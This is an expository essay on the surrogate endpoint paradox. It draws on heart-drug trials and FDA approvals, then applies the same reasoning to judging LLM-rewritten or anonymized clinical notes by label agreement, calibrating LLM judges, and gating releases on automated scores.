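Experts had disagreed about the surrogate before the trial. Leefmann relies on a history of the case by the philosopher Bennett Holman. Bernard Lown, a prominent cardiologist, believed that extra beats could lead to sudden death but had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The FDA and drug companies then organized a conference to decide whether companies had to show that their drugs reduced deaths, or only that they suppressed extra beats. In Holman's account, most speakers favored the surrogate, which was cheaper to measure, and the chair, who had industry support, cut off critical discussion. The FDA accepted suppression as an endpoint, although several of its staff said that suppressing extra beats didn't guarantee a benefit to patients.

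Leefmann assumes this history is correct without checking it independently, so the claims about the chair's conduct rest on Holman alone. But the outcome of the conference is enough to explain the mistake. The approval trials soundly tested whether the drugs suppressed extra beats, but doctors read them as if they also showed whether patients lived longer, which they did not.

Doctors may later have become too cautious about flecainide. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current role, argues that they applied the trial's result too broadly. The trial was good reason to warn against flecainide for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but doctors also began to avoid it for patients with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, whom the trial hadn't included.

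### The surrogate paradox

The trial is the standard example of what Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the surrogate paradox. Let $Z$, $S$ and $T$ again be the treatment, the surrogate and the true endpoint, with higher values of $S$ and $T$ better for the patient. Let $\text{ACE}(A \to B)$ be the *average causal effect* of $A$ on $B$, meaning how much $B$ would change on average if someone changed $A$. The paradox occurs when

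$$\text{ACE}(Z \to S) > 0, \quad \text{ACE}(S \to T) > 0, \quad \text{but} \quad \text{ACE}(Z \to T) < 0$$

Chen and colleagues showed that the surrogate paradox can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions, including one under which the treatment affects the true endpoint only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even if researchers know that improving the surrogate helps patients on average, and not just that the two are correlated, they can't infer that a treatment that improves the surrogate will help patients.

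A little algebra shows why. Suppose that a treatment changes patient $i$'s surrogate by $a_i$, that each unit of the surrogate changes the patient's true endpoint by $b_i$, and that the treatment changes the true endpoint by a further $d_i$ without involving the surrogate. The total effect on the patient is $d_i + a_i b_i$. Averaged over all patients, it is

$$\text{ACE}(Z \to T) = \bar d + \bar a\,\bar b + \text{cov}(a, b)$$

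where bars mark averages and the covariance is negative if the treatment tends to improve the surrogate most in patients for whom the surrogate matters least. People who trust a surrogate usually look only at the middle term. They can go wrong because $\bar d$ is negative, because they have misjudged $\bar b$, or because the covariance is negative. These are the three ways in which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele explained the paradox in 2013. His version also covers surrogates that are only associated with better outcomes, without causing them.

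### Harm that bypasses the surrogate

A negative $\bar d$ is the most obvious explanation for the deaths in CAST. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, discuss a proposed mechanism called *re-entry*, in which an electrical wave travels round a loop of heart tissue and keeps setting it off again. After each activation, the tissue needs a moment to recover. The wave can therefore keep going only if the loop is longer than the stretch of tissue that is still recovering behind it. The length of that stretch is

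$$\lambda = v \times t$$

where $v$ is the speed of the wave and $t$ is the recovery time. With made-up numbers, a wave that travels at 50 cm per second through tissue that recovers in 0.25 seconds has a $\lambda$ of 12.5 cm. In a 10 cm loop around a scar, it would run into tissue that hadn't recovered and die out. Encainide and flecainide slow the wave. At 30 cm per second, $\lambda$ is only 7.5 cm, so the wave can circle indefinitely. A drug could thus remove most of the extra beats that can start such a wave while making it much easier for the wave to continue.

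Re-entry probably isn't the full explanation. Lane and Tinker also mention that the drugs may have reached high levels in some patients, or that blood supply to the heart may have worsened later. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo, and re-entry alone doesn't readily explain that difference.

Another drug, d-sotalol, shows the risk of trusting such mechanisms too much. It lengthens the recovery time, which increases $\lambda$ and should make re-entry less likely. But in a trial with similar patients, 5.0% of those on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1% on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A long recovery time can itself trigger a dangerous rhythm, and Lane and Tinker write that no modern trial would allow as much lengthening as this one did.

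Hormone replacement therapy is probably another example, since it lowered cholesterol but increased heart attacks. Estrogen tablets also make blood clot more easily, which a cholesterol test can't detect.

### A common cause of surrogate and outcome

People misjudge $\bar b$ when something else affects both the surrogate and the true endpoint, as in the example with slow and aggressive tumors. There the surrogate merely had no effect, but it can also do harm. Suppose half of a group of patients have mild disease and half have severe disease. A high level of some marker is more common in mild disease, but it adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death:

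| | Mild disease | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with a high marker | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths if the marker is high | 15% | 45% |
| Deaths if the marker is low | 10% | 40% |

Among all patients, 21% of those with a high marker die, compared with 34% of those with a low one. The marker looks protective because most patients with a high marker have mild disease, but a drug that gave everyone a high marker would raise the overall death rate from 27.5% to 30%.

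Researchers later found this kind of association in the CAST data when they compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The patients with easily suppressed beats were 41% less likely to have a fatal irregular heartbeat or a cardiac arrest, and still 34% less likely after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as previous heart failure. The most likely reason is that a less damaged heart responds better to the drugs and is also less likely to fail. A doctor who compared patients who responded with patients who didn't would have seen the responders do better and could easily have credited the drugs, whose harm was apparent only in comparison with the placebo group.

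### Improving the surrogate in the wrong patients

The covariance is harder to picture. Suppose a drug raises a marker in half the patients, for whom the marker doesn't affect survival, and lowers it slightly in the other half, for whom it does:

| | Drug's effect on the marker | Months of life per point of the marker | Drug's effect on length of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients | +10 points | 0 | 0 months |
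| The other half | −2 points | 1 | −2 months |
| Average | +4 points | 0.5 | −1 month |

The drug raises the marker on average, and a higher marker prolongs life on average, but the drug shortens life by an average of one month. It has no side effects, and no common cause distorts the comparison.

Medical examples are less clear-cut. The objection to the aspirin trials was partly of this type, since a drug could reduce the number of adenomas by preventing only those that would never have become cancer. That was a reason to doubt that aspirin prevented cancer, but it wasn't evidence of harm.

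### Estimating the risk

VanderWeele turned the three explanations into questions that researchers can ask about any surrogate. MacCormick and colleagues put them this way: Could the treatment do harm without involving the surrogate? Could a common cause explain the association? Could the treatment affect the surrogate in some people while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate is fairly safe. But the answers are matters of judgment, and a "yes" doesn't prove that the surrogate will mislead. To foresee the problem in CAST, someone would have had to suspect that drugs for irregular heartbeats could cause fatal ones.

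VanderWeele considered comparisons across many trials the best way to assess the danger. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, build on a method that uses such comparisons to estimate the chance that a new trial will have a misleading result. If $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint, the dangerous case has probability

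$$P(\Delta_S > 0,\ \Delta_T < 0)$$

This depends on the size of the effects as well as on how closely they are correlated. Take a class of treatments whose effects on both endpoints average zero and follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.85 across trials, the level that the European Union asks for. If a new treatment of this class improves the surrogate, the chance that it worsens the true endpoint is

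$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin(0.85)}{\pi} \approx 0.18$$

If a class of treatments has an average effect on the true endpoint that is two standard deviations above zero, the chance of harm is only about 2%, even when effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint are uncorrelated, because nearly all treatments in the class help. A high trial-level association is therefore least reassuring for treatments that may not work.

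Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend the method to estimate the risk separately for different groups of patients. For example, a surrogate that was safe in earlier trials may be riskier in a trial with older patients.

Statisticians are still working on conditions that would exclude the paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes several recent results, including conditions that researchers can test with data and a method for assessing how far a new study could differ from earlier ones before the paradox becomes possible. The paper's own approach checks whether the surrogate correctly indicates if a treatment helps or harms across a range of possible populations. Such guarantees hold only if the new study falls within the range the researchers specified, and this is hardest to know for a new kind of drug.

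### A validation that expired

A surrogate can stop working even after it has passed the strictest tests. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.46. Buyse and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 0.88 to 1.00 for the first figure and 0.24 to 0.68 for the second. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

If the cause was the new drugs that patients could take after progression, a simple model shows how large their influence must have been. Suppose the effect on survival is the effect on time to progression plus an unrelated effect on what happens afterwards. If $V_p$ and $V_u$ are the variances of these two parts across trials, then

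$$R^2 = \frac{V_p}{V_p + V_u}$$

An $R^2$ of 0.98 means that $V_u$ was about 2% of $V_p$, while an $R^2$ of 0.46 means that it was about 117%. The time until progression could have mattered as much to patients as before, but treatment after progression now varied enough to hide the relation.

The two analyses also covered different trials, and probably different kinds of drugs, so later treatment may not explain the whole change. Either way, a researcher who relied on the 0.98 figure in a new trial would have been far too confident. Researchers could not have detected this from the original analysis, because the change came from outside it.

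### Surrogates that held up

Other surrogates have predicted patients' outcomes well. Buyse and colleagues list several good ones besides disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer. The time until cancer returns or the patient dies is a good surrogate for survival after surgery for colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma. The evidence for colon cancer comes from 18 randomized trials with 20,898 patients. In prostate cancer that hasn't spread, the time until it spreads or the patient dies is also a good surrogate.

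By contrast, tumor shrinkage and the time until progression failed as surrogates for survival in most advanced solid tumors. The successful surrogates may have worked because they are closer to the outcome. When a patient dies of an early cancer that was surgically removed, the cancer has nearly always returned first. In advanced cancer, a tumor can shrink and then grow back, and the patient may receive several more treatments between progression and death.

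Large trials of drugs that lower blood pressure also counted heart attacks and strokes, which gives blood pressure a different kind of support as a surrogate. Early HIV drugs reached patients sooner because regulators accepted the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that the virus destroys, as a surrogate for AIDS. Faster approval doesn't show that the surrogate was accurate. The evidence for viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is stronger because drug combinations that keep it very low have greatly reduced deaths from AIDS.

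### Approvals that rest on surrogates

Regulators accept many surrogates that lack comparable published evidence. The FDA publishes a table of surrogates that companies may use in drug approval trials. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) reports on a study of 37 of them, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of the 37 (59%), the researchers found no published meta-analysis of trials that measured how closely effects on the surrogate matched effects on any outcome patients experience. Few of the others had strong evidence.

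Without a meta-analysis, doctors have no published estimate of how far to trust any of these 22 surrogates. The surrogates may still be good, since the FDA may have relied on individual trials or unpublished data.

Drugs with accelerated approval need further trials to confirm their benefit, but those trials often rely on surrogates too. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* covers a 2025 study of the 50 non-cancer accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024. The FDA had converted 19 of them to regular approval, 3 were off the market or had lost approval, and 28 were still waiting. Of the 19 conversions, 10 again relied on surrogates and 9 on outcomes such as symptoms or survival. Seven products used the same endpoint for both approvals. A second trial with the same surrogate can confirm the drug's effect on that surrogate, which the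 FDA already knew about.

In cancer, the trend is towards weaker surrogates. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes a study of 385 FDA approvals of drugs for adult cancers between 2006 and 2025. These are the shares of approvals by the main endpoint and type of trial:

| | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
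| Time until progression or death | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Share of patients whose tumors shrank | 10% | 42.6% |
| Trial without a comparison group | 12.9% | 37.2% |

In recent years, most approvals based on surrogate endpoints were regular approvals, which don't carry the same requirement for a confirmatory trial as accelerated approvals. The study objects that this removes a safeguard.

There is a reasonable case for using tumor shrinkage. Tumors rarely shrink much on their own, so a trial can show that a drug is active without a comparison group, and patients who have run out of treatments may not be able to wait for survival data. However, a trial without a comparison group can't measure a drug's effect on survival, so it can't help statisticians find out whether drugs that shrink more tumors also prolong more lives.

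## Applying the surrogate criteria to transformed data

A hospital that switches from one anonymizer to another is in much the same position as a doctor who switches patients to a new drug. It wants to know whether the results will be better, and it has a quick measurement that usually goes with good results. The terms from drug trials carry over like this:

| Drug trial | Transformed data |
|---|---|
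| Patient | Source record |
| Treatment | Choice of transformation: the model, its instructions and its settings |
| Surrogate endpoint | Label agreement |
| True endpoint | Semantic fidelity, or fitness for the intended use |
| Trial | Comparison of two transformations on the same kind of records |
| Individual-level association | Records that keep their label are more often faithful |
| Trial-level association | Transformations that raise label agreement also raise fidelity |

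The true endpoint depends on the user. Label agreement is the true endpoint for a shop that only counts satisfied customers, but it is a surrogate for a researcher who studies warfarin doses. If nobody knows who will use the records later, semantic fidelity is the safer endpoint because it covers uses that nobody has thought of yet.

### Better agreement, worse records

Suppose the hospital tries two methods on the same 1,000 notes. One masks personal details, and the other has a language model rewrite the whole note. A classifier labels each note before and after, and reviewers compare every new version with its source and mark it as faithful or not. The numbers are invented:

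| | Masking | Model rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Labels agree | 900 | 970 |
| Faithful among these | 855 (95%) | 776 (80%) |
| Labels disagree | 100 | 30 |
| Faithful among these | 40 (40%) | 3 (10%) |
| Faithful overall | 895 (89.5%) | 779 (77.9%) |

Numbers like these could easily arise. Masking sometimes removes a word the classifier relies on, but it rarely adds anything. A model writes complete sentences with the usual vocabulary of a drug reaction, so its notes nearly always contain the words the classifier relies on, even when the dose is wrong.

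Within each method, notes that keep their label are more likely to be faithful. Among masked notes, 95% of those that keep their label are faithful, compared with 40% of the others. For rewritten notes, the rates are 80% and 10%. But if the hospital switches from masking to rewriting because agreement rises from 90% to 97%, it ends up with 116 fewer faithful notes. This is the surrogate paradox, which also occurred in the heart drug trial.

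The Prentice criterion fails here, because the share of faithful notes among those that keep their label depends on the method: it is 95% for masking and 80% for rewriting. If masking's rates had also applied to the rewritten notes, the share of faithful ones would have been

$$0.97 \times 0.95 + 0.03 \times 0.40 \approx 0.934$$

The hospital would have expected fidelity to rise by about 4 points, and it fell by nearly 12.

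Differences between the two groups of agreeing notes can't explain the whole gap in faithfulness. The groups don't contain exactly the same notes and, as in drug trials, comparing groups formed after the treatment can mislead. The rewriter may have kept the labels of some difficult notes that lost theirs under masking, which would lower its average. However, at least 870 notes must have kept their label under both methods. Of these, at least 825 were faithful after masking and at most 776 after rewriting.

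### Predicting the effect of the next change

Label agreement may still be useful for comparing transformations in general, even though it fails the criterion. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that a surrogate can fail the Prentice criterion and still predict treatment effects from one trial to the next, and that a surrogate can pass it in every trial without predicting them.

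The paper, from Spotify, is about companies that change a product built on a language model. They can have another model rate sample answers from the old and new versions, which is quick. Or they can run an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users. This is slower but measures what users do. The rating is the surrogate, and users' behavior is the true endpoint.

For one half of the proof, take four changes that affect users only by way of the rating, so that the Prentice criterion holds exactly for each. The link between rating and outcome differs from change to change:

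| Effect on the rating | Effect on the outcome per point of rating | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Half of the changes that raise the rating by 1 point do harm, and so do half of those that raise it by 2 points. The rating therefore doesn't help predict whether a new change will help.

Suppose instead that every change shifts the average rating and the average outcome by the same amount, while individual ratings and outcomes also vary at random, independently of each other. A single rating is then only a rough measure of quality, so knowing which version produced the answer still helps predict the outcome. The Prentice criterion therefore fails for every change, even though each change has the same effect on the rating as on the outcome.

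A developer who wants to choose transformations by label agreement therefore needs data on how each of many transformations affects both agreement and fidelity. The hospital has data on only one rewriter, which raised agreement by 7 points and lowered fidelity by 11.6 points. That is enough to reject this rewriter but not to predict how another will perform.

I know of no published test of this kind for semantic fidelity. *Tau-Eval* comes closest, but there Loiseau and colleagues compared general text measures as predictors of task performance. A surrogate test would use task performance to predict semantic fidelity.

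### Noise, mixed groups and biased judges

Even with many transformations, small samples can hide a strong relation. If the measured effects contain sampling error, the observed squared correlation is

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S\,\kappa_T\,R^2$$

where $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_T$ are the shares of the variation in the measured effects that are real. In Schultzberg's main example, the true $R^2$ is 0.6, and the shares are 0.8 for the rating and 0.5 for the outcome. A team would observe only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might discard a useful score.

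The remedy is to subtract the known sampling error from each variance before calculating the correlation. In simulations with 200 changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53.

This matters for transformed data because fidelity checks are usually small, like the 25 hospital notes that Liu and colleagues fact-checked. The correction also requires the errors in the two measurements to be unrelated. If a developer measures agreement and fidelity on the same few notes, an unusually hard batch may lower both. In one simulation, errors with a correlation of 0.5 made a true $R^2$ of 0.60 look like 0.98. Measuring agreement and fidelity on separate sets of notes would largely avoid this.

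Mixing different kinds of changes can also create a relation that doesn't exist within any of them. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes, each with an $R^2$ of 0. One group does better on both the rating and the outcome, so the pooled $R^2$ is 0.81. Something similar could happen with rewritten text if a study pooled crude anonymizers with good ones. In the differential-privacy experiments with DP-MLM, the squared correlation between sentiment accuracy and the meaning score across the five privacy settings is 0.67, but sentiment accuracy didn't help to choose between the two mildest settings.

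A judge may also treat the two versions differently. Suppose a new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge approves 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it scores the new style lower, and it approves 5% of bad answers from either. The measured share of good answers then falls by 0.25 points, although the true share rose by 2. Rating more answers would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

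For transformed notes, the bias could well favor the rewriter, because a model's tidy sentences are probably easier to classify than a doctor's abbreviations. Agreement with the correct labels could therefore rise even if the rewritten notes were no more accurate.

### Losing the evidence after release

Schultzberg uses the relation between ratings and outcomes to build a *gate*, a rule that releases a change, drops it or sends it to an A/B test. In the main example, the company accepts at most a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help. The gate releases changes that raise the rating by at least 2.94 points, drops those that lower it by at least 3.02, and sends the rest to an A/B test. It releases about 14% of changes without a test.

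Before the company introduces the gate, it measures both the rating and the outcome for every change. Afterwards it measures outcomes only for the changes it tests. If developers find ways to raise the rating without helping users, the harm comes mostly from changes that the gate releases, and nobody measures the outcomes of those changes.

In a simulation of this problem, 31% of the released changes failed to help users, about three times the promised maximum. The company detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs by monitoring the remaining A/B tests. When it also tested a random 40% of the changes that the gate would have released, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within three or four rounds of releases.

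The hospital would lose evidence in the same way if its reviewers read only the rewritten notes whose labels had changed. They would find 27 unfaithful notes among the 30 they read, but miss the 194 others (88% of all unfaithful notes) among the 970 they did not read.

### Headlines and customer support

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 comparisons in real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked.

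The corrected $R^2$ was 0.02. The gate would release a headline without a test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 headlines to a live test.

Schultzberg points out that the rating and the outcome measured different things, and a clear headline can satisfy readers' curiosity without a click, so this result isn't evidence that ratings by language models generally fail. There were also too few comparisons to rule out a relation within particular types of headline change. The result does show that measuring a score precisely doesn't make it useful, since sampling error was small for both the rating and the outcome.

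A score designed for the outcome can predict it much better. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports a strong correlation between scores in simulated conversations and results with real customers at Nubank, a digital bank. A classifier that detects drug reactions is more like the headline rating if the later user needs the dose, because it doesn't measure what that user needs.

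### Calibrating a score on a checked sample

The hospital doesn't have to choose between trusting label agreement and reading every note. It can check a sample and use the results to estimate what the score is worth. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this approach on chatbot answers:

1. A cheap judge scores every answer.
2. A more trusted and more expensive judge, the *oracle*, scores a random sample of them.
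3. A fitted curve $f$ converts each cheap score $S$ into the oracle score $Y$ that it predicts. The best version also takes the length of the answer into account, because judges often favor long answers.
4. The average converted score, corrected for the average error on the sample, is the estimate for all answers.
5. For each new model or prompt, a fresh sample shows whether the average error $Y - f(S)$ is still zero. If it isn't, the developers refit the curve or make no claim about how good the new answers are.

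The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five systems answered all of them: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the oracle was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

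| | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value | 0% | About 95% |

The ranking figures are averages over many sample sizes. With all the prompts and oracle scores for 5% of them, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of scoring every prompt with the oracle. But the raw scores already ranked the systems fairly well. Calibration mattered much more for estimating each system's quality, where the raw scores' confidence intervals were always wrong.

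The check in step 5 also worked. A curve fitted to the ordinary Llama answers also fit three of the other systems but overestimated the unhelpful answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The hospital could use the same check. A curve fitted to the masked notes would predict fidelity of 0.95 for notes that keep their label and 0.40 for the rest, which averages to 93.4% across the rewriter's notes. In a random sample of 100 rewritten notes, reviewers would find about 78 faithful ones. That is about 15 points below the prediction, and the sampling error is only about 4 points, so the hospital would be very unlikely to miss the problem.

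Because the oracle in this experiment was another language model, the results show that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's average scores, but not that either agrees with people. Landesberg and Narayan also warn against letting a model judge its own work without such a check. When GPT-4o-mini scored its own programs on a set of coding tasks, its average error differed significantly from zero.

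An average error of zero is easier to achieve than the Prentice criterion, but it guarantees less. If the score is too high for long notes and too low for short ones, the errors can cancel out. The method also estimates how many of the 970 agreeing notes are false but doesn't identify them, and a doctor reading a note needs to know whether that note is false.

### When two measurements share the same words

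Checking a sample by hand takes a lot of work, so developers may instead validate a score against another measurement that is easier to make. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) shows how two such measurements can agree almost perfectly because they use the same few words.

Two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B-it, responded to 450 prompts from XSTest, which tests when chatbots refuse requests. The score measured how much the first 50 characters of the two responses differed, and was meant to identify prompts that only one model refused. It predicted the result of a simple rule, based on typical refusal phrases in the same 50 characters, with an AUROC of 0.985. When a judge decided from the complete responses whether only one model had refused, the AUROC was 0.592, not far above guessing.

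One prompt asked for the best way to steal a car. Gemma's response began with a refusal, while Qwen's began with "Here's a thinking process" and contained a refusal later. Both the score and the keyword rule treated this as a disagreement, even though both models refused. Of the 13 pairs the keyword rule flagged, 11 were of this kind.

Weon and Kang caution that this case is inconclusive. It has only 13 flagged pairs, and the judge was unreliable. On 109 prompts that people also assessed, the judge found a disagreement in 15.6% and the people in 2.8%, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.266. When Weon and Kang reduced the number of disagreements to match the human rate, three quarters of the repeated analyses had too little data for a verdict. The figure of 0.592 could therefore be far from the true value.

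Their controlled experiment is better evidence. It used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about written passages, and replaced refusals with correct answers. The simple rule now searched the opening for the known answer, and the judge assessed whether the complete responses were correct. The researchers changed only how much of each response the score and the rule could use.

With 50 characters, the score predicted the rule's verdict with an AUROC of 0.697 but correctness with an AUROC of 0.513, about the same as guessing. The gap of 0.184 shrank to at most 0.045 once both used 120 characters or more. A developer who looked only at agreement with the rule would have considered the 50-character version the best.

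Standard opening phrases were part of the reason. In a third test, on OR-Bench prompts that models often refuse, deleting those phrases from the responses lowered the AUROC for the keyword rule from 0.866 to 0.596. Deleting the same amount of text elsewhere lowered it by only 0.042, and the AUROC for actual refusals stayed at about 0.52 either way. On HotpotQA, deleting such phrases had a much smaller effect, so something else must also have contributed there.

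The same mistake is easy to make with rewritten notes. If a classifier uses only the first 512 tokens of a document, as BERTScore does, a developer might find that label agreement and BERTScore rise and fall together and conclude that agreement measures fidelity. Neither metric would detect a wrong dose on the third page. Running BERTScore on a different part of the text can reveal the error, but only checking the dose against the source shows whether it is right.

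Few developers seem to make that kind of comparison. Weon and Kang examined 38 papers on systems that choose which model handles a request. Only 3 had checked their labels against what the labels were supposed to measure, and none had released the individual outputs an outsider would need to run that check.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Reviewers who have both versions of a note can check fidelity on the day the model writes the new one. The usual reason for relying on a surrogate, that an outcome such as survival takes years to measure, therefore doesn't apply. The remaining reason is the cost of review, which checking only a sample keeps low.

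Records are also easier to experiment on than patients. A patient receives only one drug, but a hospital can run every note through both anonymizers and compare the notes that keep their label under both. Testing twenty transformations on the same notes is also much cheaper than running twenty trials. This makes label agreement easier to validate properly, so there is less justification for using it without validation.

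Privacy is an obstacle mostly for the people who receive the data. The hospital can still compare the notes with their sources if it does so before deleting the sources.

Users without access to the sources have to assume that results from other data apply to theirs. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a similar problem when language models replace human participants in A/B tests. Unlike tests on people, which are correct by design, these tests are correct "only by assumption", and the assumptions are hardest to justify where models would be most useful. The most sensitive medical notes are probably also the ones outsiders can check least.

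Trying many transformations makes a surrogate less trustworthy if developers keep whichever scores best. Suppose 20 sets of instructions all have a true label agreement of 95%, and a developer tests each on a separate sample of 200 notes. The best will typically score between 97% and 98% by luck. Automated searches routinely select this way, and they can test revisions much faster than a drug company can revise a molecule and repeat a blood test. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau and colleagues discarded revised instructions that didn't improve the score on a small batch of texts, then picked the instructions with the best validation score.

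Tuning can raise the score by luck, and it can also raise it at the expense of the facts. A relation between agreement and fidelity that held for ordinary rewriters may therefore not hold for the rewriter that tuning selects. On this point, the comparison with medicine overstates the reliability of task metrics.

Choosing among several rewrites of the same note is harder still. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation arose because some prompts had better answers than others. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

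Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of the comparisons. Ties would be even more common with label agreement, which has only two values. If a model rewrote the warfarin note four times and every rewrite kept the label "drug reaction", the score couldn't be used to pick out the one with the right dose.

The causal relationship is different too. High blood pressure damages arteries, so lowering it can prevent a stroke, but a label doesn't cause a note to be accurate. Label and fidelity are two measurements of the same text, much as Landesberg and Narayan treat their judge and oracle as parallel measurements of one answer. Doctors can sometimes rely on biology when they apply a surrogate to a new drug, but developers have no comparable reason to expect a note with a better label to also state the correct dose.

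Fidelity is also harder to define than survival. Doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, but reviewers can disagree about whether a reasonable inference counts as an invention. A hospital that checks its notes directly will still get an uncertain figure for their fidelity, but the uncertainty will be about the content of the notes, and reviewers can reduce it by agreeing beforehand on which changes count as errors.

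## When a task metric is enough

Many people who use transformed records don't need every fact in them to be right. A hospital that only counts drug reactions can do so even if every dose is wrong. How far it can rely on a label agreement of 0.99 therefore depends on what it does with the records:

| Use | Is high label agreement enough? |
|---|---|
| Running the same classifier on the same kind of record | Yes |
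| Training a model for the same task | No, but a good train-on-transformed score is |
| Estimating a rate or comparing groups | Only if very few labels changed, or after a correction |
| Reading individual records | No |
| Keeping records for uses not yet known | No |

### Running the same classifier

Suppose the practice from the warfarin example sends its rewritten notes to a drug safety office, which runs the "drug reaction" classifier on them and never reads the text. Label agreement is then the true endpoint rather than a surrogate, because it measures exactly what the office needs.

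The office should still find out which labels changed. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 notes describe a reaction and agreement is 0.99, so 100 labels changed. If all 100 were reactions that the rewriting hid, the office would miss a tenth of the reactions that the classifier would have caught in the originals. The practice can reveal such a loss by reporting agreement separately for notes that the classifier labelled "drug reaction" before the rewriting.

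The figure also applies only to that classifier and to similar notes. If the office switched to a classifier that takes doses into account, or started receiving notes from a children's hospital, someone would have to measure agreement again.

### Training a model for the same task

A developer who wants to train a "drug reaction" classifier on rewritten notes needs the train-on-transformed test, because label agreement doesn't show whether a classifier can learn from them. If the real notes in the test resemble the ones the classifier will later label, the score again directly measures the outcome the developer cares about.

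This no longer holds if the developer uses the same notes to train a model that writes text. If the notes are false, such a model could learn that doctors usually stop warfarin after a nosebleed, and a score for labelling reactions wouldn't reveal the error.

### Estimating rates and comparing groups

Label agreement is less reliable when researchers use the labels to calculate something. Suppose they compare drug reaction rates at two practices, using 1,000 rewritten notes from each. The classifier labels all the original notes correctly, but 100 of the 2,000 labels change after rewriting, so agreement is 95%.

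Doctors at Practice A abbreviate "adverse drug reaction" to "ADR", and the rewriter often leaves the abbreviation out. As a result, 90 of Practice A's notes lose the label "drug reaction". At Practice B, 5 notes lose the label and 5 others gain it. The table compares this with a rewriter that flips 5% of the labels at random:

| | Practice A | Practice B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 20% | 15% | +5 points |
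| 5% of labels flipped at random | 23% | 18.5% | +4.5 points |
| Errors concentrated in Practice A | 11% | 15% | −4 points |

Random errors shrink the difference slightly. Concentrated errors reverse it, although agreement is 95% in both cases. Let $e$ be the label on the rewritten note minus the label on the original, with 1 for "drug reaction" and 0 for "no reaction". The error in the comparison is

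$$\text{bias} = \bar e_A - \bar e_B = -0.09 - 0 = -0.09$$

and overall agreement doesn't show how the errors divide between the two practices.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" in later estimates. In a simple comparison of rates between two groups of equal size, however, changed labels can shift the difference by at most twice their share of all labels, or 10 percentage points at 95% agreement. If one group supplies only a tenth of the records, the limit is 50 points, because all the changed labels could fall in that group. At 99.9% agreement, the limit for equal groups is 0.2 points, so researchers could safely compare the two practices without correction.

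### Wrong conclusions from model-made labels

Most of the evidence on such errors comes from social science, where researchers use models to label texts rather than rewrite them. Labeling errors happen at a different step from rewriting errors but distort the estimates in the same way.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse events than an older drug. The true effect was 1.0 on a logarithmic scale. Three artificial labellers then marked which of 10,000 patients' notes mentioned an adverse event:

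| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events on the new drug and 1% on the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
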